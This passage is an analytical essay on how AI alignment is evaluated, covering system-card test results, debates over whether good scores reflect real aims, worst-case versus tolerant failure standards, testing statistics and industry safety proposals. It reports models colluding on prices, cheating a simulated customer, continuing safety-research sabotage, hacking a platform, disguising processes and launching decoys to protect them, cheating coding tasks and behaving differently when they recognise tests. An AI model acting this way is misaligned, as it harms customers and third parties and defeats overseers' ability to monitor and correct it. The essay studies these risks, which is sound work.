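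In a test against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started a price-fixing arrangement. It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic reports that after allowing for the number of emails, Fable 5's rate of collusion was still more than twice Opus 4.8's. Together, these figures imply that Fable 5 colluded at least about twelve times as much in total, with greater activity accounting for a factor of about six and a greater propensity to collude accounting for a factor of more than two.

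Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whose wishes matter. The agents had instructions to beat their competitors, so a ruthless trader might be doing what its operator wanted. It could be well aligned with that operator in Christiano's sense, even though its competitors and customers would object and it would be breaking the law.

GPT-5.5's results were different in Petri, a public set of simulated scenarios that works for models from any developer. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged the results, so the ranking didn't depend solely on Claude's judgments of Claude models. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure, ahead of the models from other developers. Yet Fable 5 started price-fixing in the vending game and GPT-5.5 did not, which suggests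 that a model can lead in a wide range of simulated conversations and still do worse than a competitor in a long contest for profit.

The UK institute also gave models a record of an agent that had started to sabotage AI safety research, written as if the model itself had done this, and watched what they did next. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never began sabotage in the tests without such a record. The institute points out that models may never face this situation in real use. If they do, a tendency to continue would make a rare lapse last longer, and an agent with a long task has more time to continue.

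In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many agents took part, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent has a small, independent chance of failure. Anthropic found a much smaller example among Mythos 5 agents that were solving maths problems and had ended up in the same workspace by accident. They shut down one another's programs, and some disguised their own or launched decoys to protect them. Each was only trying to finish its problem. Tests on one agent at a time would give little warning of either incident, because the misbehaviour depended on what other agents were doing.

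### Whether the good scores are real

In *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi argues that a model like Mythos Preview was almost bound to look aligned, since it had the ability and every incentive to do so. The review quotes Yudkowsky's comparison to the examinations for officials in imperial China, where the cleverest candidate would probably write the best essays on Confucian ethics, because predicting what the examiner wants is a matter of skill. On this view, Anthropic could honestly claim a new high score on its alignment tests, but not that it had built its most aligned model.

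Nate Soares of MIRI would not call Mythos Preview even slightly aligned. Soares sees the early incidents as warnings about motives that nobody understands, and thinks Anthropic trained the model until the warnings disappeared. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, only partly agrees, and replies that the system card was fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for superintelligence. thezvi is closer to Soares but finds Soares too demanding, and believes for now that the model is roughly what Anthropic thinks it is.

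Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "aligned". If the word describes a model's record of behavior, Anthropic's claim is well supported, since the model misbehaved less often in most tests. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word to describe a model's aims. A good record is weak evidence of good aims if the model can tell when it is being tested, because it might behave well only then.

Mythos Preview can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the tool's output showed signs that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test. These signs appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, and in most of those turns the model didn't mention its suspicion. In real coding sessions inside the company, the same method found signs in only 7 of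 about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Later models seem to be better at telling the difference. Shown pairs of real and artificial transcripts by the UK institute, Mythos 5 picked out the real one 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview.

A model may notice a test without behaving differently, so Anthropic checked by suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising tests in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with the suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. This is evidence against the idea that the model scores well only because it recognises tests, though Anthropic concedes that it has no direct proof that the method would expose a model that was hiding something.

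Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the vending game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were only part of the simulation. A developer who saw this couldn't tell whether the model would be more honest with real customers or was using the simulation as an excuse.

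For these reasons, Anthropic relies most on evidence from real work inside the company, where there is no test for a model to recognise. But real work seldom puts a model in the strange or extreme situations where a bad aim might show. The company also distinguishes a coherent bad aim, which affects behaviour in most situations, from one that appears only in rare circumstances. (The hot mess study measured a different kind of coherence, across repeated attempts at one task.) A coherent bad aim is more dangerous, but testers have many chances to find it, whereas one that appears only rarely could escape almost any audit.

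A bad aim that is widespread and well hidden could also go undetected. thezvi thinks fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's tests, and cites one of the company's exercises as confirmation. In that exercise, Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs in code only after it had worked on several tasks that shared a memory file. An auditor who looked at one task at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

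Anthropic's experience with early versions of Mythos Preview also shows the limits of testing before use. The company spent 24 hours looking for serious problems before letting staff use the model as an agent. Anthropic admits that this testing missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only later, in monitored use. One reason was that the trouble occurred in very long sessions, which make a system more of an agent and which the company's automated tests imitate poorly.

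The company then changed its training, and it has seen no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. That supports the view that people can tolerate errors they can notice and correct. But staff were already using the model before anyone noticed the misbehaviour, so correction worked partly because none of the early mistakes was disastrous.

Anthropic also evaluates its own models, and Mythos Preview was one of the two investigators and judges in its own audit. Anthropic found no sign that the model favoured itself, and the other judge, a version of Opus 4.6, ranked the models similarly. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the new model's alignment assessment. Mythos Preview called the draft honest but mistakenly described it as being about "my alignment properties". Anthropic thought the review was broadly reasonable but slightly too warm.

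Anthropic announced that its model was the riskiest so far, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted only to flatter its product. Some results from Andon Labs and the UK institute also reflect badly on Anthropic's models. But those testers relied on Anthropic for early access, and they didn't check the rates from internal use, which come from the company's own monitoring.

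## Worst-case and tolerant standards

Whether a record like Mythos Preview's is good enough depends on the standard. Under a worst-case standard, a system counts as aligned only if it avoids unacceptable behaviour in every situation it could meet. Under a tolerant standard, it can fail and still count as aligned if the failures are rare or mild enough for its use. The threshold can be the same for every system, such as one failure in 1,000 tasks, or it can get stricter as agency and the stakes increase.

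### The case for a worst-case standard

People who work on AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that they have several separate reasons for this and tend to confuse them.

The best reason for a worst-case standard is that something may be optimising against us. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes plans, and ten clever people check each one for hidden traps. Only a tiny share of all possible plans would be disastrous, so a plan picked at random would be fairly safe. But the AI is searching for a harmful plan that gets past the checkers, and it will probably find one.

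Shlegeris reasons differently about training. Training doesn't specifically search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might find, rather than on whether any exist. If half of those models were aligned, people would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. A developer might therefore accept a small chance that training goes wrong, but shouldn't count on a misaligned agent overlooking a gap in the safeguards.

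Some of the other reasons for focusing on the worst case are about where to put effort. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works in that case also works in easier ones. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely may still study the worst scenarios because that work could make the most difference. Neither reason determines what a company should require before it releases a chatbot.

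Christiano roughly divides the alignment problem into a part where no small number of decisions matters much and a part about handling catastrophes. The worst-case standard belongs to the second part, because good average performance gives little assurance when a single decision could do irreparable harm. But Christiano admits that researchers don't yet know exactly how to define the second part.

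The standard also needs a short list of unacceptable behavior. If the list includes every wrong answer, no useful system will pass. If it includes only acts such as disabling human oversight, a system might pass and still be rude, careless and often wrong.

### The case for tolerating a set rate of failures

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers then don't need to anticipate every tricky case. The system may do badly for a while on a new kind of request, but they can train it on those requests, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

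In Christiano's formal version, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

c × ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and k is roughly how many decisions the system makes before it is trained on their results. The constant c doesn't depend on the other three. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

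Suppose c is 1, no decision can lose more than 1 unit, and k is 1,000. After 100 million decisions, the limit is 10 million units, or 0.1 per decision. After 10 billion, it is 0.01 per decision.

Agency can raise both ρ and k. A system with more reach can lose more in one decision (ρ), and a system with more autonomy makes more decisions before anyone checks the results (k). If one decision could lose a billion units, the limit on loss after 10 billion decisions would be 10 million units per decision. Even if training caught up after every decision, the limit would still be 10,000 units. A limit that high gives no protection if most decisions are worth about 1 unit.

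Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for training problems with a simple bowl shape. Neural network training problems don't have that shape, so the argument is not a proof for real systems, though Christiano still expects something similar to hold. The low-stakes condition is also about the whole world, because it requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its training or seize resources from people.

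Even then, small decisions can add up. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people couldn't understand the steps, things could still get much worse without any single disaster, so a low failure rate is reassuring only if people can recognise failures.

### A pass mark that depends on agency and stakes

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee. In this framework, misalignment can arise because the AI's objective is wrong, because people can't see or verify what it is doing, or because the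 people it affects want different things.

Fixing one of these three problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. A system with a perfect objective can still fail because nobody can check its output, and a transparent system that works almost perfectly can serve one group at another's expense. The problems can also make one another worse. In predictive policing, for example, a system may learn from biased arrest records, and the communities that suffer most from its errors have the least power to correct them.

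LaCroix also argues that as systems become more general and affect more places and more kinds of people, gaps in information, conflicts of values and imbalances of power will grow. This is a good reason to set a stricter pass mark for more powerful systems. It also makes choosing the mark partly a political decision. A hospital might accept a certain rate of lost records because the agent saves it money, but the patients, who bear the loss, would not.

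LaCroix holds that an AI has no values of its own beyond the objective its developers program. If Ngo is right that training can give a system goals that differ from its design objective, LaCroix's view leaves out the case that most worries supporters of a worst-case standard. LaCroix's solution, in which institutions manage misalignment over time, also requires that they have time to respond. A pass mark that depends on agency requires a way to compare the agency of different systems, which nobody has yet.

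### Two systems that fail equally often

A tolerant standard suits failures that are small, independent and reversible. Suppose an assistant and an agent each fail once in 10,000 tasks. The assistant answers a million cooking questions a day. Each failure spoils someone's dinner, and the developers can correct the answer. The agent maintains patient records for a group of hospitals and does 100,000 tasks a year, largely unsupervised. Each failure permanently destroys some of the records.

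| Standard | Weak assistant | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No unacceptable behaviour in any situation** | Fails if a bad recipe is unacceptable; otherwise it may pass | Fails |
| **No more than one failure in 1,000 tasks** | Passes | Passes |
| **Stricter for more agency and higher stakes** | Passes | Fails |

The two are equal by the fixed rate. The assistant gives about 100 bad answers a day and the agent destroys records about ten times a year, so the agent would even do better on a simple count of failures.

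A worst-case standard distinguishes a spoiled dinner from a lost medical history only if people decide that the first is acceptable and the second isn't, and that decision already takes the stakes into account. A worst-case standard with a sensible list of unacceptable acts is therefore closer than it looks to a pass mark that varies with the stakes. Such a pass mark also approaches a worst-case standard as the possible damage grows, because the permitted failure rate gets closer to zero.

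The agent's pass mark can vary with how much lasting damage its failures would do. Suppose the hospitals will accept a 1% chance of losing any records in a year. Over 100,000 tasks, this allows about one failure in 10 million, so the agent would have to become a thousand times more reliable than its current rate of one in 10,000. It would be cheaper for the hospitals to keep a copy of everything for 30 days, out of the agent's reach. The agent's aims and failure rate would stay the same, but the damage would be mostly reversible, so the current rate might be tolerable.

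Whether failures are independent also matters. Suppose a million copies of an agent each do one task a day, and each task has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies will fail every day. If the copies always succeed or fail together, all of them will fail on the same day about once every 27 years, and none will fail on other days. A hospital network can plan for about 100 failures a day, but it might not survive a day on which every copy fails.

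### How much testing can show

People who agree on a pass mark still need evidence that a system meets it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
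| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The hospital agent would need the 30 million trials in the last row, which is 300 years of its normal work. If each task took eight hours, a thousand copies running day and night would need about 27 years to finish. A single failure increases the number of trials needed. Showing a failure rate below one in a million, for example, would then take about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. If the developers retrained the agent to fix the fault, the testers would, strictly speaking, have to start again, because the earlier trials were of a different system.

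The trials must also be independent and realistic. Three million variations on the same thousand scenarios provide much less evidence than three million separate tasks. Tests in a simulation bound the failure rate only in that simulation, and models such as Mythos 5 can often tell a real transcript from an artificial one.

Ordinary use solves the problem of making tests realistic, but only for systems whose mistakes do little harm. The cooking assistant gets 3 million realistic trials in three days, and each failure ruins one dinner. Testing the hospital agent the same way would mean losing the records the test was supposed to protect. Testers will therefore tend to have better evidence about low-stakes systems, which need it less, than about high-stakes ones.

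The 3/n rule also assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. A trigger that comes up once in a billion ordinary tasks has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3 million trials, but someone looking for it might find it in an afternoon. No number of successful trials can show that a system would behave acceptably in every situation.

### What could support a worst-case claim

A proof can cover every case, including those that no tester would think of, but it requires an exact statement of what must never happen. Engineers can prove such things about ordinary software, for example that an agent's email program never sends a message without a person's approval. But nobody can state "never mislead a patient" precisely enough to prove it about a large neural network.

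The theorems about alignment have a related weakness. Jenner and Treutlein's 2ε bound holds for any amount of optimising power, but applying it requires first showing that the AI's values are within ε of people's for every outcome. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary actions it starts from. At present, proofs therefore support firm limits on an agent's scope much better than they support claims about its aims.

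Understanding a model's internals might eventually help with those claims. If researchers could reliably read what a model is aiming for, they wouldn't have to wait for a situation that revealed it. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment strategy, describes an exercise in which several methods uncovered important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests would not easily have shown. One method was dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. The essay notes that the conditions were relatively favourable, and that something is lost when researchers translate a model's internals into broad ideas such as a goal. Such methods provide useful evidence about a model, but the evidence is too weak to support a worst-case claim.

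The essay's main proposal is to combine many imperfect checks, which would work like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model as well as they could and examine it with several methods at once. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. After release, they would keep watching for signs they had missed.

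Anthropic did something like this with an early version of Claude 3.7. It found in tests that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training. The later checks matter too, because monitoring caught the worst behaviour of the early versions of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic doesn't expect any one check to be reliable enough, but thinks that about half a dozen good ones would catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in early human-level systems. Their combined reliability depends heavily on whether they are independent. If each of six independent checks misses 10% of misaligned models, only one in a million will get past all six. But if 1% of misaligned models can hide from all six, at least 10,000 times as many will get through.

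Repeating the process also weakens it, because a model can pass by being aligned or by evading the checks. If the checks miss 1% of misaligned models and the developers keep retraining until a model passes, each misaligned model they produce has a 1% chance of passing.

| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
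|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |

A success after a long series of failures is therefore a bad sign, unless the developers learned enough from the failures to improve their methods. Anthropic thinks that excellent versions of all its proposed checks might remain reliable through thousands of rounds, but that an unlucky developer with only two or three checks could go wrong after a handful of rounds.

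The company recommends that red teams deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past the checks. If the teams succeed, the checks need work. If they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

The approach openly gives up on highly confident arguments for safety, so it can't meet a worst-case standard. Anthropic also expects it to start failing once systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get around the checks in ways no human tester could anticipate. The company hopes that earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. This seems reasonable for agents at about the human level, but it relies on methods that don't exist yet for the most powerful agents, for which a worst-case standard is most appropriate.

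### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The bumpers essay sets a bar for alignment by saying that developers should go ahead with a model only when they no longer see warning signs, though it deliberately doesn't say how confident they should be. Company safety frameworks start from capability instead. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, developers can have novices carry out a simulated version of the key steps with and without the model and compare their success rates.

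The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI describes two thresholds in its announcement of that version. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. Models that reach the High threshold must have safeguards.

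Capability triggers these requirements, but the safeguards are meant to reduce total risk. A well-aligned model could cross a threshold because terrorists might misuse it, and a badly aligned one could stay below every threshold because it was too weak to do severe harm. The hospital agent might destroy records every month without coming near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company says its other safety work covers many lesser harms, so this isn't necessarily a gap in its protection. But passing the framework's tests doesn't make a model "mostly aligned" in any of the usual senses.

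Parts of the framework do concern agency. The announcement lists long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests. All three depend on what a model would do as well as what it can do.

In a separate statement on AI policy, OpenAI argues that safeguards must become stronger as the technology becomes more powerful. It also argues that developers should slow the growth of capability if they can't otherwise meet certain safety bars.

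### The proposals of late 2026

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, goes further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

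Perfect alignment alone would not remove these limits on capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the proposal's warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Bengio's plan, by contrast, limits agency to allow time to make agents safe.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post with the same title, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there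 are no limits". That is too harsh if companies later agree on a number, but until they do, the proposal can't restrict anyone.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, defends this choice in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by arguing that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. A single score for prediction could then help companies compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

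The main difficulty is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), another post by thezvi on Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses. Thezvi still welcomes perplexity as one measure among several.

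In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the result would carry over, especially since a cap would give companies a strong reason to find other ways to improve.

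Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining figures and offered to work on shared measures, but also described drawbacks of basing a limit on them. According to Lorica's summary, such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the extra time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan argues that because alignment is so uncertain, AI systems must not be left to improve themselves without human oversight.

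If companies responded to a cap on perplexity by doing much more reinforcement learning, they might build models that were no better at predicting text but pursued goals much more persistently. Reinforcement learning can teach models to work towards a result over many steps, and Bengio suspects that it also gives them unintended drives. The cap could therefore make systems more agentic and possibly less aligned.

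| Proposal | What developers must show or limit | Kind of bar |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bumpers | No remaining warning signs of misalignment | Alignment, with no fixed level of confidence |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards for models that could contribute to severe harm | Total risk, with capability as the trigger |
| OpenAI's November proposal | How far AI may exceed people, given the safeguards available | Capability |
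| Kaplan's reply | No new limit; better measures for setting one | Capability, with concern for human oversight |

None of these sets a bar for agency itself, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer. It proposes to track how much of Anthropic's AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two are largely about scope, which is easier to observe than a model's aims. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, so they can check these figures and report incidents.
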